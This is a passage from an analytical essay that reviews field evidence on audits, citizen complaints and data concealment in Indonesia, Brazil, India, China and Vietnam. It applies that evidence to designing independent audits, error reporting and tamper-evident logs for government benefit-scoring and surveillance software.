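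Complaints ought to work better for benefits than they did for road materials because a family, like a worker owed wages, knows when its payment stops and has good reason to complain. But a hidden risk score is as hard for a family to check as missing gravel. An office that runs a scoring system could also easily repeat the trick with the forms by collecting complaints from the people least likely to have any.

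### What happens after a finding

In Java, about 20% of spending was still missing even when an audit was certain, partly because officials were not certain to be punished. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages had kept their expenditure ledger incorrectly, and 17% lacked receipts. Such findings are embarrassing but do not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted.

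The auditors read their findings aloud to neighbours and voters at an open village meeting. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6%. In an earlier version, *Monitoring Corruption* (2005), he adds that audits were especially effective where the previous election result pointed to a close race. Auditors in a closed autocracy can't rely on such elections.

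Avis and colleagues found that an audit in Brazil raised the likelihood of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%. Most of the increase came in municipalities with their own court. To learn why corruption fell, they built a model in which a mayor chooses how much to steal. Theft can lead to legal trouble or lose the mayor votes, and voters can replace the worst mayors. They fitted the model to the data and then removed one effect at a time.

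By this method, legal punishment accounts for 72% of the reduction in corruption, the fear of losing votes for 28%, and the replacement of bad mayors for less than 1%. The exact shares depend on the model, and the "legal" share also includes every harm to the mayor other than lost votes, such as a damaged reputation. A simpler comparison supports the ranking, since mayors in their second term, who could not run again, responded about as strongly as those in their first. But that comparison is imprecise, so the electoral effect could be larger.

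If the shares hold, about 2 points of the 7.9% reduction would remain in a country whose courts never punish an official. Without real elections, those 2 points would disappear too. But a ruler can dismiss, demote or jail an official without an independent judge, and in the model any penalty outside elections has the same effect as a court's. An internal audit unit with the leadership's backing might therefore deter local abuse as well as Brazil's auditors did, or better. The ruler also decides whom to spare, though, and may spare officials with a protector in the capital and offices whose wrongful refusals save money.

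### Who picks and pays the auditor

Auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for the central government and had no stake in the villages and towns they inspected. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that an audit cost plants about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently did not take them all.

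Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and a lottery placed about half of them in a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited without warning to repeat one in five of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

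False reports that a plant was within the limits fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on plants in the new one, so their honesty depended more on the arrangement than on their character. Some false reporting continued, and 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

The plants in the new system then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty.

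The experiment introduced the four changes as a package, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a plant that can choose its auditor will still look for a lenient one, even if the fee is fixed. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the research network behind the study, the regulator later made random assignment and double-checking part of its rules.

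Gujarat's regulator was checking private companies and gained from knowing the truth about them. A government that audits its own software has less reason to want an honest auditor. A ministry that hires a consultancy to certify its scoring system repeats the old arrangement in Gujarat, where companies chose and paid their own auditors, and it can expect a favourable report at a low price.

| | Indonesia | Brazil | Gujarat (new system) |
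|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The central government | The federal government | The researchers, by lottery and from a central fund |
| Independent measurement | Engineers dug up the roads, for research only | None as a routine | Engineers repeated 20% of readings |
| Chance of inspection | Raised from 4% to 100% | About 9–26% per mayor's term | Three audit visits a year |
| Likely penalty | Shame, lost votes | Police action, conviction, lost votes | Fines, closure, loss of utilities |
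| Main result | Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% | 7.9% fewer corrupt acts | 80% fewer false reports of compliance |

### A sample audit of a benefit-scoring system

An audit of software can use the same features, although this is an inference from audits of roads, grants and chimneys and has not been tested. Suppose a benefits agency scores all the households it pays, and its staff work from the highest scores and stop payments to 10,000 households in a year. The state audit institution wants to know how many of those households were entitled to their money.

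The body commissioning the audit should choose the auditors by lot and pay them from its own budget, so that neither the agency nor the software vendor can influence them. The auditors should then draw 400 of the 10,000 cases at random from the treasury's payment records, because a list from the agency may omit awkward cases. The agency knows in advance that the draw will happen but not which files will come up. Each case has a 4% chance of selection, but if an official has wrongly stopped payments to 20 families, there is a 56% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

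Caseworkers from another region decide the 400 cases again by hand. They see the documents and can call the family, but they do not see the score or the original decision, which might sway them. If they find that 80 of the 400 families should have kept their money, the error rate is 20%, give or take about four points. The auditors can then report that the agency wrongly cut off roughly 1,600 to 2,400 families.

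The reviewers' work needs checking too. A second team can decide one in five of the cases again, similar to the rechecks by engineers in Gujarat. The audit institution can also mix in invented files whose correct answers it knows. These would serve the same purpose as Olken's test roads, by showing how often careful reviewers make mistakes. Both teams should apply the law itself rather than the agency's manual, because the manual may contain the error the auditors are looking for.

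Comparing groups takes a larger sample. If one in ten of the stopped cases concerns a migrant family, a sample of 400 will contain only about 40 such cases, too few to distinguish a real ten-point gap in error rates from chance, so the auditors can draw 400 cases from each group. If 12% of the decisions against citizens and 24% of those against migrants are wrong, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sampling by group requires a record of who is a migrant, which the agency may not keep or may refuse to share.

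To find deliberate misuse, auditors should check the system's logs for officials who overrode a score, changed a family's recorded income shortly before the software ran, or stopped a payment without any score. They should also examine some ordinary entries because, as the extra jobs for relatives in Java suggest, an official who knows that auditors check overrides may alter the income figure instead. An agency can edit its own logs, so auditors need to receive a copy as the system writes them.

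The penalty has to be clear beforehand. For example, the agency might have to repay the 80 families and reopen the other 9,600 cases, and an official whose tampering appears in the logs might face dismissal. An audit that checks only for a risk assessment and a written policy will produce accurate findings with few consequences, like the missing receipts in Java.

### No core sample for fairness

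Olken's engineers could measure the gravel in a road without relying on anyone's opinion of the village. Some benefits decisions cannot be measured this way. An auditor can check tax records when entitlement depends on income, but careful reviewers will disagree about whether two people live as a couple or whether a family is in hardship. An auditor cannot confidently detect an error rate lower than the rate at which reviewers disagree.

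Deciding cases again also tests only whether officials followed the rules. In the Dutch childcare scandal, reviewers who applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule while the highest court still upheld it would have confirmed thousands of ruinous decisions. Similarly, if the leadership wants the software to flag the relatives of dissidents, a system that does so will pass an audit against the leadership's rules.

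Evidence about software also disappears faster than evidence about a road. A family's circumstances change, and the agency may retrain the model or move a threshold. Unless the agency keeps every version and the data each one ran on, auditors will examine a different system from the one that caused the harm.

Risk scores are harder to judge than decisions, because a score is a prediction about many households. If the software gives 100 households an 80% risk of overpayment, about 20 of them should turn out to have been paid correctly, and that doesn't make their scores errors. An auditor can only judge the scores of whole groups, and there are several reasonable ways to do it. In the following example, one group has twice as many overpaid households as the other, and the software flags 80% of overpaid households and 10% of correctly paid ones in both groups.

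| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid | 200 | 100 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Correctly paid but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flagged households that were correctly paid | 33% | 53% |

The software treats the groups equally by one test, since a correctly paid household has a 10% chance of being flagged in either group. It is harsher on group B by another test, because more than half of the flagged households in that group were paid correctly. Unless the software becomes nearly perfect, it cannot pass both tests while overpayment is more common in one group than in the other. An auditor can calculate both figures, but deciding which kind of equality the law requires is up to parliament and the courts in a democracy, and up to the government that bought the software where neither is independent.

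## Field experiments with complaints and disclosure in one-party states

An audit begins only when somebody in government orders one, but citizens can complain without one and anybody can read published error rates. Complaints and published data might therefore expose wrongs that a ministry would rather leave alone. Researchers have tested both in China and Vietnam, where one party controls the courts, the press and the careers of the officials who receive the complaints. None of the experiments involved AI, but two came fairly close, one concerning a refused welfare benefit and the other readings from automatic sensors.

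### A refused benefit

China's minimum livelihood guarantee, or dibao, pays cash to households whose income is below a line that the local government sets. Many households that qualify do not get it. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu posted a request for help with dibao on the government web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties.

The request came from a fictional man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that they were supporting his sick mother and a son at school, and that the residential committee had told him he was not eligible. Each county was randomly assigned one of four versions. About a quarter of the counties received only this request. The others received a version that added a vague threat to act together with people in the same situation, a threat to report the problem to higher officials, or a claim to be a loyal, long-standing member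 of the Communist Party.

| What the man added | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read | Reply with direct information on eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Others nearby have the same problem and may act together | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| He will report it to higher officials | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| He is a loyal Party member | 36% | 25% | 18% |

The two threats raised the reply rate by 10 and 8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The 4 points that Party membership added could also be due to chance. Most people who commented on the wording beforehand thought the hint at joint action was too mild to have any effect.

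County officials made three-quarters of their replies public when the man hinted at joint action, compared with about two-thirds when he sent the plain letter or threatened to go to their superiors. Chen and colleagues suggest that officials who fear a group can reassure all its members with one public answer, while those who fear a superior want to settle the matter before the bad news spreads.

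A reply did not mean that the man would get benefits, and some officials merely told him that he had left out his address. More than half of the counties ignored even the most effective version of his letter. Another 766 counties had no forum, or none that accepted the post. Still, a family whose payments stop because software flagged it is in much the same position as this man. It knows that the office has refused it, may not know why, and has to persuade someone to review its file.

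### Plants whose emissions anyone could look up

China's environment ministry requires the country's largest polluters to run sensors in their chimneys and waste pipes. At the start of 2020, the 24,620 such plants produced more than three-quarters of industrial emissions. Since 2013, local authorities have had to publish each plant's hourly readings next to the legal limits. A team designated by the ministry installs the equipment, cameras record it, and the ministry uses software to find suspicious readings. More than a third of the plants broke the law in 2019, even though both regulators and citizens could see which ones did.

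The local environmental bureau must confirm a bad reading on site before it can issue a fine, and before imposing a heavy penalty it must also give a warning and inspect again a month later. Bureau officials told researchers that local politicians press them to spare important employers, but that a protest over pollution could end a career, so leniency is the safer choice as long as nobody complains.

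Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested the effects of complaining about violations. The experiment ran from 6 May to 31 December 2020 and covered all 24,620 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about one plant in seven to a control group and filed no complaints about its violations. For five in seven, a volunteer complained privately about a violation by sending the bureau a direct message, using the ministry's website or hotline, or phoning the plant. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. The public and private complaints used essentially the same wording.

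Each day an algorithm listed the plants that had exceeded a limit, and twelve environmental science students checked the list without knowing which group a plant belonged to. Many alarms were false, for instance because a sensor had kept running after production stopped, and the students confirmed only 5,366 of 12,596 apparent violations. Volunteers from three environmental groups then filed 2,941 complaints, leaving out the control plants and any plant they had already complained about that week.

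On an average day, 0.94% of the control plants broke a pollution limit. Private complaints cut that rate by about 24%, and public ones by about 62%. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' smoke by 12.2% and average chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. Private complaints had much smaller effects on both, too small to distinguish from chance.

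Nearly all of the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. Many dropped below 40% of the limit, rather than to just under it, where the Gujarat plants' reported readings so often fell. Inspectors had explained that such drops were possible because almost all large plants already owned the necessary equipment and switched it off at times to save energy.

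A bureau with few inspectors might have moved them from plants without complaints to plants that received complaints. Buntaine and colleagues tested this by varying the share of plants open to complaints, 95% in some cities and 70% in others. Control plants, which were not open to complaints, did not pollute noticeably more in the 95% cities, and the air there contained about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide, although this difference is only weakly significant.

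Buntaine and colleagues gave the same main figures in their 2022 working paper and in a January 2024 summary. Their emphasis changed somewhat between the working paper and the published version. In the working paper's abstract, they present the effect of "likes" and "shares" as their second finding, while in the published abstract they write that public complaints "appear to tilt regulators' focus" from growth towards avoiding unrest.

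### Why the public complaint did more

A second lottery selected half of the public posts, and a promotion company added about ten "likes" and "shares" to each, where a post would otherwise get fewer than one. The bureaus' reply rate rose from 15.5% to about 21.5%, an increase of some 40%. Replies became twice as long, and the share that included proof of a site inspection or audit rose by nearly 65%. The added clicks were three to four times what such posts normally attracted, and officials apparently took them as a sign that more people might join in.

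The research team found little support for other explanations. Public posts did not prompt other citizens to file more complaints. Telling both the bureau and the plant in private worked no better than telling one of them, so the advantage of a public post is not simply that both can read it. Several private complaints about the same violation had no more effect than one. Bureau chiefs in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion is closer, responded more strongly to public complaints than chiefs who had just started, which fits the idea that fear for their careers drives the response.

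Half of the private Weibo messages included a threat to take the matter to higher officials, and it made no measurable difference, while a similar threat in the county experiment raised the reply rate by 8 points. The likely reason is that superiors could already see the pollution data. A county's welfare refusals are much harder to see from the provincial capital, so superiors would learn something new from a complaint. Threats to report government AI errors to higher officials should therefore matter most where the central ministry has no error data of its own.

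Reply rates are also a poor guide to results. Officials gave 1,161 formal responses to the 2,941 complaints, about 39 for every hundred, but answered only about a fifth of the public posts. Private complaints must therefore have drawn replies more often, even though they did less to stop pollution. The comparison is rough, because different plants kept offending in each group. Still, a complaint office that answers every caller within ten days may be changing very little.

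Quiet reporting can still work when it tells officials something they do not know. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* describes a 2021 study by Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt of heavily polluted urban waterways that the central government had ordered cities to clean up. Citizens monitored the water, a non-governmental organisation shared the results with local governments, and pollution fell. With the chimney sensors, by contrast, regulators already had the readings and needed a reason to act on them.

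### Rating cities for the central government

Unlike a complaint, which puts pressure on an office over one case, a published rating compares whole governments. China's central government requires cities to disclose how they manage pollution, but many neglect to do so. In *Non‐Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019) describe a randomised experiment with the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, a non-governmental organisation in Beijing. The organisation publicly rated some city governments on how well they complied with the disclosure requirement.

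The rated cities disclosed significantly more after one year, and the improvement lasted into a second year of ratings. According to China Development Brief's *Study finds that monitoring of local governments by NGOs improves compliance*, the ratings did not make the public more dissatisfied about pollution. Anderson and colleagues conclude that NGOs help the central state oversee local governments, and can do so as long as they do not increase public discontent.

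That condition is in tension with the Weibo results, where public complaints worked because local officials feared discontent. Anyone who monitors a local government in such a country has to worry city officials without alarming the central government. Pollution was a suitable issue because the national leadership had declared a "war on pollution" and the offenders were companies and city bureaus.

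The ratings also measured only disclosure. Cities published more of what the law required, which is useful to whoever reads it, but that does not mean their air got cleaner. Similarly, a group that rated cities on whether they published a list of their AI systems might get longer lists without learning whether the entries were true.

### Profiles of delegates in Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly holds sessions in which delegates question ministers. For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) worked with VietnamNet, a prominent online newspaper, to create web pages for 144 of the 463 delegates, chosen at random. Each page carried the delegate's part in debates, transcripts of questions to ministers, and a scorecard. VietnamNet updated the pages throughout one session of the assembly.

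Supporters of such projects hope that publicity will make delegates work harder. In Uganda, which holds competitive elections, a pilot study found that members of parliament with public scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. In Vietnam, the pages profiling delegates made no difference on average. But in provinces with more internet subscribers, where more people could presumably read the pages, profiled delegates participated less. Where about 8% of people subscribed, as in the two largest cities, profiled delegates asked significantly fewer questions than delegates without a page and criticised ministers over 12% less.

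At the 2011 election the profiled delegates were also 10% less likely to return to the assembly. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages. Instead, the authorities had more often declined to renominate these delegates or had placed them in districts that were harder to win. They suggest that the leadership finds outspoken delegates useful while debate stays contained, but wants the public to believe that delegates and leaders agree, so it tolerates these delegates less once anyone can look up the transcripts.

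James Anderson (2013) argues in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank working paper, that the same results predict a benefit from transparency. The disagreement is over how to interpret an effect that falls as internet access rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a web page raises a delegate's criticism of ministers by 4% in a province with no internet, and that each additional percentage point of subscribers takes 2 points off that effect. The page then has no effect where 2% of people subscribe, and reduces criticism by 12% where 8% do. Malesky and colleagues stress the places where the effect is negative. Anderson points out that more than 80% of delegates come from places where the estimated effect is positive.

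He makes two further objections. Delegates from provinces with more internet access already criticised ministers more, and internet access is itself a form of openness, so more openness went with more criticism. The profiled delegates also differed significantly from the others before the experiment started. If the lottery happened to pick unusually talkative people, they would probably have spoken less afterwards even without a web page.

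The positive effect Anderson finds for most delegates is too small to distinguish from zero, so it does not support the claim in his title. His objections do weaken the case for harm. If fewer than 20% of delegates were in provinces with a negative estimate, the finding of harm rests on perhaps thirty of the 144 profiled delegates. Internet access was not randomly assigned, and those delegates' provinces also differed from the rest in many other ways. The election losses do not depend on how those estimates are interpreted, but initial differences could have affected them too. On balance, the pages brought no measurable improvement, despite hopes that publicity would embolden a parliament without free elections, and there is a fair chance that they led some delegates to lose their seats.

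### Complaints and error data for government AI

The polluting plants could comply easily by switching their equipment back on. A district welfare office can also correct itself easily if its staff have been stopping payments whenever the software flags a family, without opening the file. Once a complaint worries them, they can restore the money and start checking, unless someone in the office suppresses the complaint first. But if the error is in a national model, staff can only override it one family at a time, and an official who overrides too often may have to explain why. Complaint offices are therefore likely to be more effective against careless use and local abuse than against a fault in the model itself.

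Published error data would need the same features as the emissions readings. Those were reported for each plant alongside the legal limit, and the office under scrutiny had little chance to change them. For a benefits system, a ministry could publish quarterly figures for each district showing how many payments the software had led staff to stop, how many of those decisions were wrong, and the maximum permitted share of wrong decisions.

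Suppose the error limit is 5% and caseworkers from elsewhere re-decide 100 random cases per district each quarter. A district exactly at the limit would show 15 or more errors less than once in a thousand quarters, so 15 errors would be good evidence that a district had exceeded it. With 300 districts, this requires 30,000 reviews a quarter. Somebody has to establish each wrong refusal by hand, whereas a chimney sensor takes a reading every hour at almost no cost. The need for manual review is probably the greatest obstacle to copying the Chinese system.

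Publication would not be enough on its own, since a third of the plants broke the limits even though their data were public. In the experiment, people checked the data every day. Twelve students each spent four to five hours a day weeding out false alarms, while filing a complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes. A country that publishes AI error rates but has no independent group to read them should expect little change.

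If such a group exists, it should complain in public where it safely can. An official who receives a private complaint learns that one person is unhappy, but if the complaint is public, the official also knows that other people have seen it, can see whether anything happens next, and may have the same problem. This last point matters a good deal for benefits, because families cut off by the same software usually have no way to find one another.

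But the volunteers on Weibo were complaining about companies, whose readings were public, and they revealed nothing about themselves. A mother who posts that a computer wrongly stopped her benefits, by contrast, must reveal her income, perhaps her illness or divorce, and her dependence on the office she is criticising. An organisation can spare her this by posting the district's error rate instead of her case.

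Police systems are even harder to hold accountable through complaints. About 80% of the county forums in the dibao experiment required a name and 60% a phone number. Someone whom face recognition has flagged at a protest is unlikely to give either, so a complaint office would hear mainly from people the system had misidentified.

### When the complaint is about the leadership's own policy

Researchers have understandably not tested this case in China. Buntaine and colleagues used channels that national policy explicitly encouraged citizens to use, and they consulted organisations that had been complaining for years and reported no reprisals. Chen and colleagues chose dibao partly because questions about it are common on the forums and would not look suspicious. The experiments therefore show how officials behave on subjects where the leadership has invited complaints. In a summary for a general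 audience, *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution* (2022), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues say that social media works this way "at least in certain domains".

When a complaint concerns a national policy, the local official who receives it cannot grant what it asks for and can only try to get the sender to drop it. Publicity then also threatens the national leadership, which controls the censors. Fewer than 5% of the county forums displayed a new post before an official had reviewed it. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that Chinese censors mostly allow criticism but delete posts about real-world collective action. Under that rule, censors would probably leave up a family's post about its own stopped payment, but they might delete one that gathered several hundred such families to demand the software's withdrawal.

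The experiment on Vietnam's delegates comes closest to a test, because the delegates were questioning ministers. If Malesky and colleagues are right, greater visibility made the delegates more cautious, and the authorities removed some of them anyway. Even if Anderson is right, publicity did not measurably help the delegates.

Private complaints may therefore work better than public ones at the top of government. A ministry that has bought a faulty model might quietly withdraw it after a confidential report showing what the errors cost, but defend it after a public campaign because giving in would encourage the next one. No experiment has compared the two approaches. A confidential report helps only if the ministry wants the errors to stop, and the families cannot tell whether anyone has read it.

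How a complaint is framed can matter as much as where it appears. Someone who complains that the software misread a tax record is asking the state to apply its own policy correctly, as the fictional man did when he asked for dibao, while someone who complains that the software treats migrants as suspects is asking for a different policy. Many people who object to the policy will sensibly complain about an error in their own case instead. They will get their own payments back, but the model will keep scoring everyone else as before.

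When the authorities have ordered the abuse, even a successful complaint can make matters worse. If police cameras mistake a man for a protester and he complains, the police may well correct the record because they want to find the actual protesters, and the correction makes the system slightly better at finding them.

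## Leaked records and monitoring data: what officials hide from their superiors

The complaint experiments measured how often an office replied and how much a plant polluted afterwards. They could not show what the office then told its superiors, and researchers cannot randomly assign officials to hide corruption or report it. But officials' files sometimes leak, and governments sometimes change how they collect a figure, which lets researchers compare readings from just before and just after the change. The most detailed studies of leaked files and of such changes come from China and concern online complaints and pollution. A ministry that oversees scoring software in hundreds of districts depends on similar summaries and readings.

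### The complaints that stayed in the prefecture

In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of a prefecture's Communist Party propaganda department in south central China. A prefecture is the level of government between county and province. Propaganda departments try to shape public opinion and also monitor it, and each must report what it finds to the department one level up. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) call the prefecture J. Prefecture. They found 643 monitoring reports in the archive, which described 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014. The department kept some reports inside the prefecture and emailed others to the province, with subject lines such as "Provincial Leaders Please Inspect". Pan and Chen could see both what the prefecture knew and what it passed on.

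Pan and Chen concentrated on January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. After removing duplicates, they had 1,412 complaints, of which the prefecture had sent 590 (42%) to the province. They read each complaint to see whether it accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, illegal fees or violence. They also read the biographies of the 14 members of the prefecture's top party committee. Six of the twelve counties were places where at least two of the 14 had worked or grown up.

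| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| A county with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| A county without such ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

(The article's text gives 31% for the prefecture government, but its counts and its regression both give 22%.)

The province learned, for example, of accusations in one county that a police chief had tortured suspects and left them without water for about 30 hours, but not of accusations in another county that about ten city enforcement officers had beaten citizens outside a conference on petitions and social stability.

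The prefecture had recorded over a third more accusations against the connected counties than against the others, but because of the omissions, it reported almost the same number about each group to the province. Provincial officials reading the reports would have thought the two groups equally troubled.

Pan and Chen found little support for innocent explanations of why complaints were left out, such as that they were hearsay, too minor for the province, or matters the prefecture could settle itself. Complaints from personal experience were no more likely to reach the province than hearsay, and complaints that needed provincial action were no more likely to reach it than those that did not. Complaints that affected a group were 46 percentage points less likely to reach it than those that affected one person or household, although they would be expected to matter more. After controlling for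 these factors, accusations against the prefecture government were still 21 points less likely to reach the province than other complaints. The evidence that the prefecture also protected counties connected to it is weaker, because the 11-point gap between connected and unconnected counties is significant only at the 10% level.

The prefecture hid complaints mainly by leaving them out of its reports to the province. It tended to delete accusations against itself from the websites it ran, but those held only 16% of the complaints. It had no power over national platforms such as Weibo, where most of the hidden complaints stayed online for anyone to read, including provincial officials. The province apparently did not look there itself. The complaints the prefecture did pass on were real. Omitting a complaint is safer for an official than forging a report, which can be checked against the facts,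 because the official can always say the complaint seemed unimportant. Pan told Stanford News, in *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China’s anti-corruption drive*, that however good data-mining tools become, "there is still someone writing a report".

This evidence comes from one prefecture, and Pan and Chen cannot be certain the emails are genuine, though they think the archive is too large and complex to be fake. Provincial leaders may also have heard about some of the hidden cases by telephone or from the police. Nobody has established how many of the accusations in the complaints were true. The prefecture's leaders also had more to gain from concealment than leaders of some other prefectures, because they were still seeking promotion while their provincial superiors had already reached a senior party rank. Pan and Chen estimate that between 20% and 83% of Chinese prefectures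 had a similar arrangement.

Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found that local newspapers in China underreported corruption scandals involving senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in them. The underreporting was greater when the official was well connected.

### Altering the reading

Automatic monitoring seems to let governments collect data without relying on officials who may have reasons to distort it. China tried this with air pollution. Leaders of Chinese cities are judged partly on air quality, and for years their own staff helped produce the figures. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happened to the official readings when monitoring became automatic.

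Cities switched monitoring systems on different days, and the researchers made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after each switch. A city's factories, traffic and weather do not usually change sharply on the day its monitors do, so a sudden jump in the readings must come mainly from the way they are taken. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher, which means the old system had been reporting only about three-quarters of what the new one measured. The jump alone does not show whether the old readings were deliberately altered or poorly measured, but either way residents had been told the air was cleaner than it was. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch.

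Once monitoring was automated, tampering shifted from the figures to the air reaching the sensors. The environment ministry reported that local staff sprayed water near monitors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes removed it when the readings looked implausibly low.

In 2016 the central government took over the operation of nearly all its roughly 1,500 stations from the cities. It chose six private firms by tender, gave each two groups of cities scattered across several provinces, and paid them itself. These rules resemble the new system for auditors in Gujarat. But Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities got around them by giving the firms other work. Local environmental bureaus buy their own monitoring equipment and services, and they began to buy more from whichever firm ran the city's official stations.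 That firm's chance of winning a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose party secretary was still young enough to be promoted.

After the first such contract, reported pollution at the city's stations fell by 3% to 5%, while satellite estimates for the same places showed no significant change. Local regulators also issued fewer air pollution penalties to factories within 15 kilometres of a station, but not fewer water or noise penalties.

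These contracts were not assigned at random, and satellite estimates are much less precise than ground stations, so they could miss a small real improvement. But the satellite and ground-station readings moved together before the contracts and diverged immediately afterwards, which is hard to explain unless the firms were returning a favour. Regular comparisons with satellite data could serve the same purpose in China as the engineers' surprise rechecks did in Gujarat.

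### Cleaning only what the monitor measures

Officials can also improve only what an instrument measures, without tampering with it. A water monitoring station detects pollution from upstream but not from a factory just downstream. In 2003, China's central government began to link officials' promotion to readings from stations that it had mostly placed for scientific reasons in the 1990s.

He, Wang and Zhang, in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared polluting firms a few kilometres on either side of these stations. Those just upstream emitted at least 57% less chemical oxygen demand, the measure of water pollution used in the complaint experiment, than those just downstream. They were also about 24% less productive, mainly because they had spent heavily on equipment that cleans waste water but adds nothing to output. Stations and factories might have ended up where they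 are for reasons that explain the gap, but several findings count against this:

- The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, and only in polluting industries.
- It was large where the city's party secretary could still hope for promotion, and small and insignificant elsewhere.
- In 2004, upstream firms paid higher discharge fees than downstream firms, although they polluted less.

*Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018), a set of slides on the same research, describes a city government's internal order from December 2017. The order closed a list of polluting firms until the readings at three monitoring stations met the national standard.

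The policy did clean up water. Average readings improved by more than half a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial emissions fell nationally. But the stations measured the stretches of river that officials had most reason to clean, so the readings probably overstated the improvement. The productivity gap was also larger at automatic stations than at those where technicians tested the water by hand. Where officials could still influence the figures, they had less need to clean the river. Officials therefore make more real effort when records are harder to fake, but they direct it to the places where the measurements are taken.

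According to *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. The effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant, according to a summary of the study by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2025).

Companies exploit such gaps too. Alarms at water stations go off when the concentration of pollutants passes a limit, and rain dilutes the pollutants. *Pollution in the Rain* (Zhao and Yuan, 2026) compared daily readings from 147 automatic stations with rainfall between 2014 and 2019. After heavy rain, pollution fell where there was little industry upstream but rose where there was a lot, because factories had been storing untreated waste water on dry days and releasing it in the rain. Zhao and Yuan estimate the yearly total at 75,000 tons, equal to 43% of the cut in industrial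 emissions that the government was aiming for in 2016–2020. The practice dropped sharply when inspectors from Beijing came for a month, but returned to its old level within a month of their leaving.

The government has responded with more monitoring. A regulation in force since January 2026 promotes further automation, as Xinhua reported in *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025). The news site Sixth Tone adds that companies must monitor their own emissions, keep the records for at least five years and publish the data. Polluters therefore control the records, but outsiders can check the data they publish.

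### Who writes the record of a scoring system

Caseworkers enter the income figures that scoring software uses, and local managers count and summarise the complaints, so both can distort the record as officials did in J. Prefecture and the polluted cities. An office can omit complaints against its own staff from its monthly summary, or complaints from a whole neighbourhood that lost its benefits at once. If software writes the summary, someone still chooses which complaints it receives. If a caseworker changes a family's income before the software runs, every later entry will accurately record a decision based on a false figure, much like readings from a sensor with cotton in it. If the ministry checks only decisions to stop payments, an office can leave new applications undecided for months, and its error rate will fall while families go without money.

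### Records sent automatically to a higher level

As in the sample audit of a benefits agency, auditors can receive a copy of each log entry as the system writes it, on a server that the state audit institution controls. Each entry would include the score, the model version, the threshold, the official's decision and any change to the family's data, with the old and new values. Chinese guidelines from 2025 provide for log audits, which would be much more useful with these copies.

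A hash chain makes later changes to records detectable. The software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an entry from March changes its fingerprint and every one after it. An auditor who noted the latest fingerprint on 30 June can recompute the chain in December and see whether anyone has changed an entry from the first half of the year.

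A chain protects entries only after they are made, so it cannot detect a false income figure typed in at the start or a decision that a manager makes by telephone and never records. Auditors can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a record that the office does not control. If the treasury stopped 10,000 payments in a district and the log has entries for only 9,400 of them, auditors should ask about the other 600. The Chinese monitoring firms show why the contractor that runs the server should not be allowed to sell anything to the offices whose records it keeps.

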